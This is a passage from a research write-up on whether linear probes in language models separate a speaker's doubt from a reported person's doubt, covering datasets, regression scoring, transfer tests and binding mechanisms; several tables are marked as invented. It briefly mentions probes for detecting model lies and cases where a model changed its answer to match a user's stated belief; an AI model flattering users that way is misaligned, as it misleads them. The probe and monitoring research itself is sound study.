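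Datasets that do vary the degree of doubt usually keep the holder constant. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), the holder is always whoever answers the question. A language model wrote 50 responses to the same question at five levels of confidence, from high confidence to declining to answer, and people then annotated such responses.

| Material | Attitudes | Holder | Truth or plausibility of p |
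|---|---|---|---|
| Belem and colleagues | 14 expressions of certainty or doubt | one reported person | true, false or uncheckable |
| Nguyen and Salim | 18 expressions | speaker | true or false |
| Sridhar and colleagues | modal verbs, such as "should" and "could" | speaker | not varied systematically |
| *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* | five levels of confidence | speaker | correct answers |
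| *Projection inferences* | 20 verbs and similar expressions | speaker (ratings) | more or less plausible |
| Kane and colleagues | 725 verbs and similar expressions | people in the reported event | removed |
| Suzgun and colleagues | "believes" or "does not believe" | speaker or one or two reported people | true or false |
| *OmniToM* | beliefs without degrees | characters in a story | true, false or unknown |

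Suzgun and colleagues come closest to a swapped-holder pair. One of their templates is "James believes that p. Mary does not believe that p", and another swaps the names. The two versions contain the same words, but "does not believe" doesn't specify a degree of doubt. The question is also always about the person who believes p, so a model can get every answer right by always saying "yes". Asking about the other person as well would fix this.

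The stories that Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used for their probes do cross two points of view. In one, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor either sees this or doesn't. Each version of the story comes with the statement that the pitcher contains almond milk or the statement that it contains oat milk:

| Noor sees the swap | Statement | True according to Noor | True according to an all-knowing observer |
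|---|---|---|---|
| yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | oat milk | no | no |
| no | almond milk | no | yes |
| no | oat milk | yes | no |

All four combinations of the labels occur, as in the grid for Mary and the speaker. But the labels record only whether each party would accept the statement, and the observer is never in doubt.

In the dataset by Ying and colleagues, the situation determines how uncertain someone is. They created 20 animations of a player who moves through a maze to reach one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and the keys may be hidden in boxes, so the player has to guess where to look. Forty-two people watched ten animations each and wrote sentences about what the player believed at the start and at the end. The researchers excluded eight of these people and about a third of the remaining sentences, which left 241 sentences about current beliefs and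 228 about initial ones. These add up to 469, though the paper gives a total of 464.

The sentences use a wide range of expressions, as in "The player is unsure what color the key in box 2 will be." But few state a precise degree of doubt. Only 56 contain a probability expression such as "likely" or "uncertain", and 112 a modal verb such as "might" or "must".

Two other groups, of 94 and 104 people, rated how likely a selection of these sentences were to be true, given what the player had done so far. Ying and colleagues compared the ratings with a program that infers the player's beliefs from their actions. For example, if the player walks past box 2 to open box 1, they probably think the key is more likely to be in box 1. The program checks whether the inferred probability reaches the minimum for the expression in the sentence. Its results correlated with the human ratings at 0.76. When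 the program assumed that the player knew where all the keys were, the correlation fell to 0.10, so the ratings depended on what the player could know and not just on where the keys were. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reached 0.52 when given images, written descriptions and examples of human ratings.

The holder is always the player, so the dataset can't separate two people's doubts. But the same idea works for a swapped-holder pair if the two people have different evidence:

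- "I looked in the red box, and Mary didn't."
- "Mary looked in the red box, and I didn't."

If neither person has other information, the one who looked knows whether the key is in the red box and the other doesn't. The two sentences contain the same words and no hedge. "Both of us looked in the red box" and "Neither of us looked in the red box" cover the cases where both people know and where neither does. A person who didn't look is undecided, so the label should be "unsure" rather than "doubtful". Allowing for that difference, a researcher could test whether a probe trained on "certain" and "doubtful" also responds to uncertainty that no word in the sentence expresses.

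## Scoring a probe when the speaker and the reported person disagree

When a dataset varies Mary's doubt and the speaker's independently, a researcher can measure how much each of them affects a probe's score. Let N be 1 if the speaker doubts that the bridge is closed and 0 if the speaker is certain of it, and let M be the same for Mary. The researcher then fits a regression to the scores of all the test sentences:

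score = a + b·N + c·M + d·N·M

The following average scores are invented:

| Sentence | N | M | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I consider it certain that the bridge is closed, and Mary considers it certain. | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| I consider it doubtful that the bridge is closed, and Mary considers it certain. | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| I consider it certain that the bridge is closed, and Mary considers it doubtful. | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
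| I consider it doubtful that the bridge is closed, and Mary considers it doubtful. | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

The constant a is the score when both are certain, 0.10. The speaker's doubt alone raises the score by b = 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, and Mary's doubt alone raises it by c = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. If the two effects were additive, the last sentence would score 0.90. It scores 0.80, so d = −0.10.

The coefficient b is the effect of the speaker's doubt when Mary is certain. When Mary doubts too, the effect is b + d, or 0.50, so the average effect is b + d/2 = 0.55. The average effect of Mary's doubt is c + d/2 = 0.15. This probe responds mostly to the speaker's doubt and somewhat to Mary's.

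The scores of the two sentences in which the speaker and the reported person disagree differ by b − c, which is 0.40 here. If b − c is zero, a probe gives both sentences the same score, so it can't distinguish the speaker's doubt from the reported person's, however large b and c are.

### Why accuracy on the disagreement sentences matters most

Four idealised probes, which output 1 for doubt and 0 for certainty, would give these average outputs over a grid that contains both clause orders:

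| What the probe follows | Neither doubts | Only the speaker | Only Mary | Both | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone's doubt | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| The speaker's doubt | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mary's doubt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The last clause | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The next table gives their accuracy when the correct label is N, the speaker's doubt. The last column covers sentences that mention only the speaker's attitude, such as "I consider it doubtful that the bridge is closed."

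| What the probe follows | Full grid (%) | Holders disagree (%) | Speaker only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone's doubt | 75 | 50 | 100 |
| The speaker's doubt | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mary's doubt | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| The last clause | 75 | 50 | 100 |

The probe for anyone's doubt is wrong only when Mary doubts and the speaker doesn't, in which case it outputs 1. This is one of the four cells in the full grid, and one of the two where the speaker and Mary disagree. Neither this probe nor the last-clause probe makes mistakes on sentences that mention only the speaker, so testing only on such sentences would not reveal a problem with either.

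These two probes have the same accuracy in every column, but their values of d differ. A probe that follows the last clause gives b = c and d = 0, but so would a probe that counted the doubters, with outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 2. Fitting the regression separately for each clause order distinguishes these last two. For the last-clause probe, b is 1 when the speaker's clause comes last and 0 when it comes first, while for the counting probe b is the same in both orders.

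Real probes give graded scores, so AUROC on the disagreement sentences is more useful than accuracy. If the speaker's doubt is the positive case, an AUROC near 0.5 means that the probe doesn't distinguish the speaker's doubt from Mary's, and one near 0 means that it tracks Mary's doubt instead.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) found a similar reversal for two other variables that usually agree: whether a model's answer is correct, and whether the model judges it correct. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about film actors. For each question, Lu took one right and one wrong answer and asked the model whether each was correct, keeping only confident judgements. Lu then computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right ones.

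This direction should rank right answers above wrong ones. Lu tested it on the other subject, using only answers that the model misjudged. In all eight tests, it tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that the model rejected, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87 for this reversed order. The direction therefore followed the model's judgement, even though the labels recorded correctness.

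Lu also computed a separate direction for each variable by averaging over the other, much as b + d/2 averages over Mary's attitude. The direction for the model's judgement transferred to the other subject with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93, while the one for correctness got only 0.17 to 0.44, still below chance. One possible reason is that averaging over a yes/no judgement removes only part of the model's confidence from the correctness direction. Among the answers it endorses, the model is probably more confident in the right ones. A balanced grid avoids this problem for doubt because Mary's exact degree of doubt is unrelated to the speaker's, but the problem could recur in natural text, where people's opinions tend to agree.

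### What a probe can learn from different labels

Training a probe on sentences that mention only the speaker shows what it learns when nothing forces it to distinguish the speaker's doubt from other people's. On the full grid, b will be much larger than c if the probe relies on the speaker's doubt, and about equal to c if it relies on anyone's doubt or on the word "doubtful". This is the relevant experiment for a monitor already trained on such sentences.

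Training on the full grid shows what a linear probe can extract from the hidden states. Mary's doubt doesn't help predict N, so a probe trained on N has to isolate the speaker's doubt. Likewise, a probe trained on M has to isolate Mary's. A researcher can also label a sentence as doubtful if either of them doubts. Three of the four cells then have the same label, and a probe that always outputs "doubt" gets 75% right, so the researcher should give the remaining cell three times the weight of each of the others.

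A linear probe can reach high accuracy on the "either" label even if the model doesn't represent doubt in general. If the hidden states contain the speaker's doubt along one direction and Mary's along another, the probe can add the two and set a threshold between 0 and 1.

A similar objection applies to an experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Besides separate probes for the protagonist and the all-knowing observer, they trained a single probe to choose among the four combinations of what the two accept as true. It worked on some attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these heads represent the two beliefs jointly and can indicate, for instance, whether they are the same. But a probe can identify the right combination by reading each belief separately, so it could succeed even if the model never compared them.

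A stricter test uses disagreement itself as the label. No weighted sum of N and M can detect it, because the scores of the two disagreement cells would add up to the same total as those of the two agreement cells:

(a + b) + (a + c) = a + (a + b + c)

The disagreement cells therefore can't both score higher than both agreement cells. If a linear probe succeeds anyway, the hidden states contain something beyond two separate signals. But in the sentences with "consider", that could be just whether the same adjective occurs twice, so the holders should sometimes express the same attitude in different words, such as "doubtful" and "dubious".

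### Training on one holder and testing on another

A transfer matrix gives the result for each combination of training holder and test holder. In this invented example, the numbers are AUROCs on new propositions, and each sentence mentions one holder:

| Training holder | Test: speaker | Test: Mary | Test: Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Mary | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Tom is again the control for the change from third person to first. If a probe trained on Mary failed for both Tom and the speaker, it would probably depend on something specific to the sentences about Mary.

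The high numbers in this matrix have two possible explanations. The model may represent everyone's doubt in the same way and also track whose doubt it is, or the probe may respond to doubt, or to doubt words, regardless of the holder. We can't distinguish these explanations using sentences with a single holder, because the score could reflect only that person's doubt.

Perfect transfer is similarly ambiguous in other research. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe for lies in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history), the probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on each of the other two. The paper still warns that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the answers instead of anything specific to deception.

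For doubt, the decisive test is to add an ending that singles out one holder of a swapped-holder pair:

- "I consider it certain that the bridge is closed, and Mary considers it doubtful. As for Mary,"
- "I consider it certain that the bridge is closed, and Mary considers it doubtful. As for me,"

The researcher applies the probe at the final comma of the sentence in which Mary doubts and the speaker is certain, then at the same point in the swapped sentence, in which Mary is certain and the speaker doubts. If the model can apply a general representation of doubt to each person, the score after "As for Mary" should be high in the first sentence and low in the swapped one, and the reverse after "As for me". A probe that detects doubt regardless of who holds it would give both sentences the same score with either ending. Comparing the two sentences with the same ending also cancels any effect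 that the words "me" and "Mary" have on the score by themselves.

Equal scores would be harder to interpret without the ending. At the full stop after "doubtful", nothing indicates whether the speaker's or the reported person's attitude matters, so the hidden state might contain both even if the model represents them separately.

### Published results on transfer between holders

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a transfer matrix showing how well probes trained on a speaker's doubt detect a reported person's doubt, and vice versa. Transfer experiments on uncertainty, such as those by Srey and colleagues, usually change the questions or the answer format but still test for the model's own uncertainty.

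Studies of belief come closer, but they tend to train a separate probe for each point of view. Zhu and colleagues found that probes on many of Mistral 7B's attention heads could identify what the observer accepts. For the protagonist, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, though those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) also trains separate probes for the two perspectives, in models that process video as well as text.

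Any test of whether a probe transfers from one person's uncertainty to another's also needs a baseline for changes in wording. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that representations of the all-knowing perspective are fairly stable, while those of other people's beliefs change with the wording of the prompt, even where it shouldn't matter. So if a probe did worse on Mary's uncertainty than on the speaker's, the researcher would have to check how much its score also dropped when only the wording about Mary changed.

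The closest numbers come from Steele and colleagues, who tested transfer between a person's belief and reality. Their models read, for example, "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The researchers searched for a small part of the hidden state that would change the model's answer when they copied it over from a different story, rather than scoring a probe. The part that changed the answer about Anna's belief was also 87% to 95% as effective at changing the answer about the real colour, depending on the model.

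They also found parts of the hidden state that determine whether the model gives the believed colour or the real one. These parts hardly transferred, since using the one for belief in place of the one for reality, or the reverse, achieved at most 28% of the effect. So the content can transfer well even when the points of view are clearly separate. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, reports that the transfer extends to fictional, counterfactual and past situations. But the experiments tested colours rather than degrees of doubt, and compared a belief with reality rather than with a speaker's view, so the results only suggest what might happen with doubt.

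In their experiments on belief and reality, Steele and colleagues also compared texts that state what Anna believes with texts where the model has to infer it from what she saw. In the base models, which had no instruction tuning, transfer between the two was 74% to 97%. In an instruction-tuned Qwen model, it was 89% from inferred to stated beliefs but only 47% from stated to inferred. A transfer matrix should therefore include both directions. A similar test for doubt could use the sentences in which only one person looked in the red box.

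### Comparing the directions of two probes

A researcher can also compare the weights of a probe for the speaker's doubt, w_N, with those of a probe for Mary's, w_M. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(w_N, w_M) = w_N·w_M / (‖w_N‖ ‖w_M‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so even a cosine of 0.2, an angle of 78 degrees, would be far larger than expected by chance.

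Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained probes on 16 sets of questions to predict whether the model's answer would be right. Probes trained on different sets mostly had directions nearly at right angles to each other, and most did little better than chance on other sets, though probes for three sets of maths problems worked well on each other's sets. They conclude that models have several distinct kinds of uncertainty. The uncertainty is always the model's own, so a difference between two of these directions can't reflect a change in who is uncertain.

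Small cosines are weak evidence of separate representations when the probes are inaccurate, because random errors in the weights push the cosine towards zero even if both probes estimate the same direction. Many of these probes were inaccurate. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the probe's own question set ranged from 58% to 76%, where guessing would give 50%.

To estimate this effect for doubt, one can split the training propositions in half and train both probes on each half. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two speaker probes have a cosine of 0.4, the two Mary probes also have a cosine of 0.4, and a speaker probe from one half has a cosine of 0.3 with a Mary probe from the other. If the errors in the two halves are independent, the cosine between the speaker and Mary directions without errors would be about 0.3/√(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.75. The errors would then have made the directions look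 much less similar than they are.

The cosine can also mislead because it ignores how much the hidden states vary along each axis. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used a weighted version for probes that separate true from false statements:

cos_Σ(w_N, w_M) = w_NᵀΣw_M / √(w_NᵀΣw_N · w_MᵀΣw_M)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. In an invented example, two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), so their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which makes them look almost opposite. If the axes are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 1, the weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, because the probes give similar scores on this data.

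In experiments by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which is almost a measure of transfer itself, so the 98% figure is less surprising.

The weighted cosine therefore depends on the test sentences. If Mary and the speaker always agree, perfect probes for the two have a weighted cosine of 1, even if the model represents their doubts separately. On the full grid, N and M are uncorrelated, so the same probes have a weighted cosine of 0. Only the full-grid value is informative about holders.

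### Margins of error

The 480 swapped-holder pairs in each of the dataset's final tests come from just 20 statements and their opposites, with 24 closely related pairs each. When each statement contributes m pairs and ρ is the correlation between results for the same statement, the variance of the average is larger than for independent pairs by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the probe orders 60% of the pairs correctly and ρ is 0.2 (both numbers are invented). The factor is 1 + 23 × 0.2 = 5.6, so the 480 pairs provide about as much evidence as 86 independent ones. Ignoring this gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 64%, which suggests that the probe does better than guessing. The corrected interval runs from just under 50% to 70%, so the result could be due to chance.

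In practice, ρ is unknown, and a bootstrap avoids having to estimate it:

1. Draw 20 statements at random from the 20 in the test, allowing repeats, and include all the sentences about each statement and its opposite.
2. Compute b, c, d and b − c for this sample.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

The interval for b − c matters more than whether b and c each differ from zero. A probe could have a clearly positive b and a c that just misses statistical significance, even though the two coefficients hardly differ.

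This procedure treats the probe as fixed. Another set of training propositions would have produced slightly different weights, so for the transfer results in his main table, Lu also resampled the training questions and recomputed the directions each time. He averaged each result over a fixed range of layers, from 40% to 80% of the network's depth, instead of reporting the layer with the highest test score, which would make the result look better than it is. He also compared the results with those for shuffled training labels and for random directions of similar length.

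### When the probe finds no difference between holders

If the interval for b − c includes zero, the experiment may have been too small. To conclude that the holder makes practically no difference to a probe, the researcher has to set a range of negligible differences in advance and then show that the whole interval lies within it. Steele and colleagues, for instance, set a limit of 30% for transfer between their parts for belief and reality before testing two more model families.

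Even a precise null result applies only to one probe reading one token at one layer. Steele and colleagues found that the part of the hidden state that carried the colour was shared between belief and reality, yet a linear probe on Qwen2.5 7B perfectly distinguished colour words in clauses about belief from those in clauses about reality. An analysis of the shared part alone would have missed this. Similarly, the output of a probe trained on sentences about one holder may not depend on the holder, even if the hidden states contain that information. Training a probe on the full grid with N as the label is a fairer test of whether they do.

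If that fails too, two checks help to interpret the failure. The first is to ask the model what Mary thinks and what the speaker thinks. If it answers correctly for both members of swapped-holder pairs, it must process the difference somewhere, and the probe has missed it. The second is to train a probe the same way on sentences such as "I ordered tea, and Mary ordered coffee", labelled by who ordered tea. If this probe also fails, the method may be unable to detect which property belongs to whom at that token, and we can conclude little about doubt in particular from the first probe's failure.

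Failed transfer doesn't rule out a general representation either. In Llama 3.3 70B, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements performed close to chance (AUROCs of around 0.55) on cases where the model had changed its answer to match a user's stated belief. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. So a single direction could work for all of them, even though training on one kind of data hadn't found it.

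A general direction may still be just a sum of several specific ones, as Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues suggest. When they added directions to the activations of a smaller Llama model, most of the specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers, while the general one slightly reduced it. Similarly, a doubt probe that works for both Mary and the speaker could be adding up two separate signals.

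## How a network could link each doubt to its holder

Whether one probe can detect both Mary's doubt and the speaker's depends on how the model links a person to a degree of doubt. A hidden state could represent everything that a sentence mentions (Mary, the speaker, doubt and certainty) without representing who is doubtful and who is certain.

### Why a sum of features loses the holder

Suppose that a model has one vector for Mary, r_M, one for the speaker, r_S, one for doubt, d, and one for certainty, c, and that the hidden state at the full stop is their sum. When Mary doubts and the speaker is certain, the hidden state is

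h = r_M + d + r_S + c

When they exchange attitudes, it is

h′ = r_M + c + r_S + d

The two sums are the same vector, so every probe, linear or not, must give both members of a swapped-holder pair the same score, and more training data can't change that. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* makes the same point with digits, where a sum of features for 2, 1 and 7 doesn't distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1.

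A network could use a separate feature for each combination, such as "Mary doubts" and "the speaker doubts", so that the two sums differ. But it would need new features for every person it reads about, and the scheme itself would not make "Mary doubts" more similar to "Tom doubts" than to "Tom ordered tea".

### A code that multiplies holders by degrees

A tensor product code combines roles with fillers by multiplication. Here the roles are the holders and the fillers are their degrees of doubt. The product r⊗d is a table in which the entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of r times the j-th number of d. The two sentences now give

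h = r_M⊗d + r_S⊗c

h′ = r_M⊗c + r_S⊗d

and the difference between them is

h − h′ = r_M⊗(d − c) − r_S⊗(d − c) = (r_M − r_S)⊗(d − c)

This is zero only if Mary and the speaker have the same vector, or if doubt and certainty do.

A linear probe can read Mary's doubt from this code in two steps. The first uses a vector u with u·r_M = 1 and u·r_S = 0, which exists unless r_M and r_S lie along the same line. Multiplying the table by u removes the speaker's part and leaves d for the first sentence and c for the second. The second step uses a vector v with v·d = 1 and v·c = 0. Together they give

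score = Σ uᵢ vⱼ hᵢⱼ

This is a weighted sum of the entries of h, so it is a linear probe with weights u⊗v.

In an invented example, r_M = (1, 0), r_S = (1, 1), d = (2, 1) and c = (0, 1). Then u = (1, −1) and v = (0.5, 0) meet the conditions.

| | First row of the table | Second row | First row minus second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary doubts, speaker certain | (2, 2) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) = d | 1 |
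| Mary certain, speaker doubts | (2, 2) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) = c | 0 |

A real hidden state is a list of numbers, and the model may mix the entries of the table before storing them. The probe still works if the mixing preserves the information, but it needs different weights.

The code also affects how to interpret comparisons between probes. If a probe for Mary's doubt has the weights u_M⊗v and one for the speaker's has u_S⊗v, the cosine between them equals the cosine between u_M and u_S, so it can be zero even though both probes use the same v to recognise doubt. Transfer can fail for a similar reason. A probe that learns the difference between doubt and certainty from sentences about the speaker learns r_S⊗(d − c), and its response to Mary's doubt is proportional to r_S·r_M. If r_S and r_M are at right angles, the probe doesn't transfer, although the model represents doubt in the same way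 for both people.

### How well the code fits real models

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* fits a tensor product code to hidden states at the full stop of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". The roles are subject, verb and object, and the fillers are 77 occupations and five verbs. The fitted code explained over 60% of the variance in Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 13B and GPT-OSS 20B, and over 90% in three models designed to produce one vector per sentence.

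The researchers then computed probes directly from the fitted code, and these were about as accurate as trained probes. They also used the code to change a model's answers. After "the actor will see the student", the model should complete "the student will be seen by the" with "actor". Copying hidden states from a prompt about a linguist can change the answer to "linguist". The researchers calculated the required change from the code, without running the linguist prompt, and obtained nearly the same effect at every layer and token, with correlations above 0.999.

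For these models, accurate probes for subject and object already rule out a plain sum, which would be the same for "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor". They don't rule out a separate feature for each combination of word and role. In the experiments on changing answers, the fitted code had 128 × 4 = 512 entries for only 159 combinations, so it could have given each one its own unrelated vector. In a more informative exploratory experiment, the researchers withheld some combinations from training, and the code still worked for them. For doubt, the equivalent test would fit the code to sentences in which Mary is never doubtful, then predict the hidden states for sentences in which she is. The sentences in the paper all have the same simple structure, and none reports an attitude.

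### Zhu and colleagues' probes for a character's belief

A 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues comes closer to studying attitudes. They gave Mistral 7B stories from the BigToM collection, such as the one about Noor and the oat milk, each followed by a statement. They then probed the output of every attention head at the last token. The table gives the accuracy of the best head, averaged over 100 random splits of the data, for the all-knowing observer's view (the "oracle" label), the protagonist's view and the four combinations of the two.

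| Probe | Best head (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 97.8 | 50 |
| Protagonist | 78.3 | 50 |
| Four combinations | 79.0 | 25 |

The four-way result is weaker evidence of a representation of Noor's belief than it seems. The labels depend only on whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw her coworker swap the milk. A probe can therefore identify all four combinations of labels by detecting "sees" or "does not see" in the story and separately detecting whether the statement is true, even if the model doesn't represent what Noor believes.

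The protagonist label is a harder test. Noor accepts a true statement if she saw the swap and a false one if she didn't. A weighted sum of the two facts, whether the statement is true and whether she saw the swap, gets at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. The best head was only about three points above that limit, though Zhu and colleagues found that all of their top ten heads were significantly above it. Small neural networks were generally more accurate than linear probes, as one would expect if many heads contained both facts without combining them.

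To test whether the models use these directions, the researchers steered Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B by adding a multiple of a probe's direction to the outputs of each model's 16 most informative heads while it answered questions. In the table, "true" and "false" give the percentage of correct answers when the character's belief is true or false, and "both" gives the percentage of scenarios in which the model answered both versions correctly.

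| Direction added | Mistral: true | Mistral: false | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true | DeepSeek: false | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Protagonist accepts | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Oracle rejects | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Protagonist accepts, oracle rejects | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

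The last direction had the largest effect on false beliefs. In DeepSeek, it raised accuracy on false beliefs by 27 points but lowered accuracy on true beliefs by 10, and the combined score for both versions hardly changed. Pushing the model towards the outdated answer, whether or not the character saw the change, would have this result. Mistral's combined score did rise, from 31% to 58%, but Mistral had started with a strong bias towards the current state of the world, so even a general push in the other direction could help.

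The effect carried over to a second collection of stories, ToMi, where the directions found on BigToM raised Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs from 63.8% to 71.0%. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same. By contrast, the protagonist probe's own direction had almost no effect on Mistral's answers. So a direction that lets a probe predict a belief doesn't necessarily change what the model says about that belief.

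### Later evidence on belief probes

Bortoletto and colleagues extended these experiments to more model families in 2024. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, belief representations became better and more reliable with model size and instruction tuning. Steele and colleagues report that, in the same follow-up, information about reality appeared in the earliest layers, while information about the protagonist's belief appeared only at intermediate depth. That order would make sense if the model has to work out the belief from the events of the story.

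The multimodal version in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* uses 1,296 pairs of videos and texts about two agents in a grid of rooms, where a closed door blocks an agent's view. Many heads in the model LLaVA-Next-Video separated "true" examples from "false" ones. However, an example counts as false if it shows the wrong perspective or draws the wrong conclusion about the agent's belief. A probe could therefore do well partly by detecting a mismatch between video and text, so this isn't a clean replication. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) also finds the most informative heads in the middle layers of multimodal models.

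Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, report a sharper separation between a person's belief and the model's own knowledge. An automated research system ran the experiments, mainly on the small model Pythia 1B. The input states, for example, that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and the model has to give either the location James believes or the real one. Switching off one attention head reduced accuracy on questions about the person's belief from 86% to 34%, but accuracy on questions about the facts only fell from 78% to 71%. If the head had only shifted the balance between the two answers, switching it off should have raised accuracy on the facts.

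Switching off three other heads reduced accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the person's belief to 100%. A general shift toward the believed answer would explain this result just as well, because a model that always answers "Los Angeles" gets every question about James's belief right and every question about reality wrong.

### Binding identifiers spread over several tokens

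A plain sum fails when all the information has to fit into one vector, but a model can use several tokens. In Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, the model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and has to say which city each person lives in. The proposed mechanism gives both members of a pair the same identifier, k:

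hidden state at a name = f(name) + b(k)

hidden state at a country = g(country) + b′(k)

"Alice" and "France" carry the first identifier, and "Bob" and "Thailand" carry the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose identifier matches his. Addition is enough here because each hidden state contains only one name or one country.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by estimating the difference between the two identifiers and using it to swap them. In LLaMA 30B, swapping the countries' identifiers reduced accuracy from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model placed Alice in Thailand's capital and Bob in France's. Swapping the names' identifiers had the same effect. When they swapped both, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had no noticeable effect.

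Identifiers estimated from other tasks also worked. In a version with three people, identifiers from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the original identifiers and 33% for guessing. But one question-answering task relied on a different method, so the mechanism isn't universal. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) also finds, across nine models and ten tasks, that retrieval by position is unreliable for items in the middle of a text, and that models combine it with two other mechanisms.

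If a model binds doubt in this way, the hidden state at "doubtful" contains the doubt and an identifier, but not necessarily the information that Mary is the doubter. A linear probe at that token could detect whether the first or second person mentioned is doubtful, but not who that person is. Giving the probe the hidden states at both "Mary" and "doubtful" wouldn't be enough, because it would have to check whether their identifiers match, and a weighted sum can't do that. The model's attention can, because it multiplies a vector from one token by a vector from another.

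### Looking back at the story when a question comes

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced a similar mechanism from start to finish as a model answered questions about beliefs. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a different drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. The main results come from 80 examples that Llama 3 70B answered correctly.

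Suppose that Bob fills a container with beer, Carla then fills another with coffee, and the question is about Carla's belief about her own container. The proposed steps are:

1. The model marks each character, container and drink as first or second.
2. The hidden state at each drink also receives the marks of the matching character and container.
3. When the question comes, the model uses the marks for Carla and her container to find the right drink's mark, here "second".
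4. It looks back at the drink with that mark and retrieves "coffee".

To separate the last two steps, Prakash and colleagues used a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her container with tea. They copied the hidden state at the final token of this prompt into the original prompt. Copying it at a layer after the 56th changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so the hidden state there contains the drink itself. Copying it at layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both prompts. At those layers, the copied state must have contained the mark "first", which the model then used to retrieve the first drink in the original story.

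When the text states that one character can see the other's actions, the model performs another lookback to retrieve what the observed character did. A similar step might be needed for sentences such as "I looked in the red box, and Mary didn't."

Prakash and colleagues suggest that models look back because they process a text before they reach the question. A probe applied at the full stop may therefore miss each person's degree of doubt, because the model may not yet have retrieved it, even if it can answer questions about both people. The model is more likely to retrieve Mary's doubt after an ending such as "As for Mary,". Steele and colleagues found a separation between a colour and the point of view, which fits this account.

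### What has to hold for degrees of doubt

These studies of beliefs concern what a character believes, not how strongly. The belief is usually either true or false, or about something simple such as a colour, a drink or a city. Extending the results to doubt requires several assumptions.

The model must represent a degree of doubt as a property that it can bind to a person, as it binds a drink to a container. The degrees should also have an order. In the tensor product code, they could be points on the line from c to d, with "probable" closer to c than "possible" is. If a model instead had an unrelated vector for each word, moving Mary's part a third of the way from certainty to doubt would not produce a meaningful intermediate answer.

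A text can also contain more than one proposition. If Mary doubts that the bridge is closed but is certain that the ferry is running, r_M⊗d + r_M⊗c doesn't record which proposition she doubts. The code needs a third factor for the proposition, as in r_M⊗d⊗p. Such a code is plausible because Prakash and colleagues found three-way links between characters, containers and drinks. It is less certain that "I" works like a name, because all the characters in their stories have names.

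A model could answer a question about Mary's doubt without representing doubt, by finding the word "doubtful" and copying it. In the experiment with the drinks, the model only had to find "coffee" and repeat it. Copying is less useful when the question asks for a probability, or when the text expresses uncertainty only through who looked in the red box.

### Changing one person's doubt and questioning the model about everyone's

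A causal test changes the part of the hidden state that supposedly carries Mary's doubt and checks which answers change. In the following invented example, both people start with the same moderate view, so that their certainty can move in either direction:

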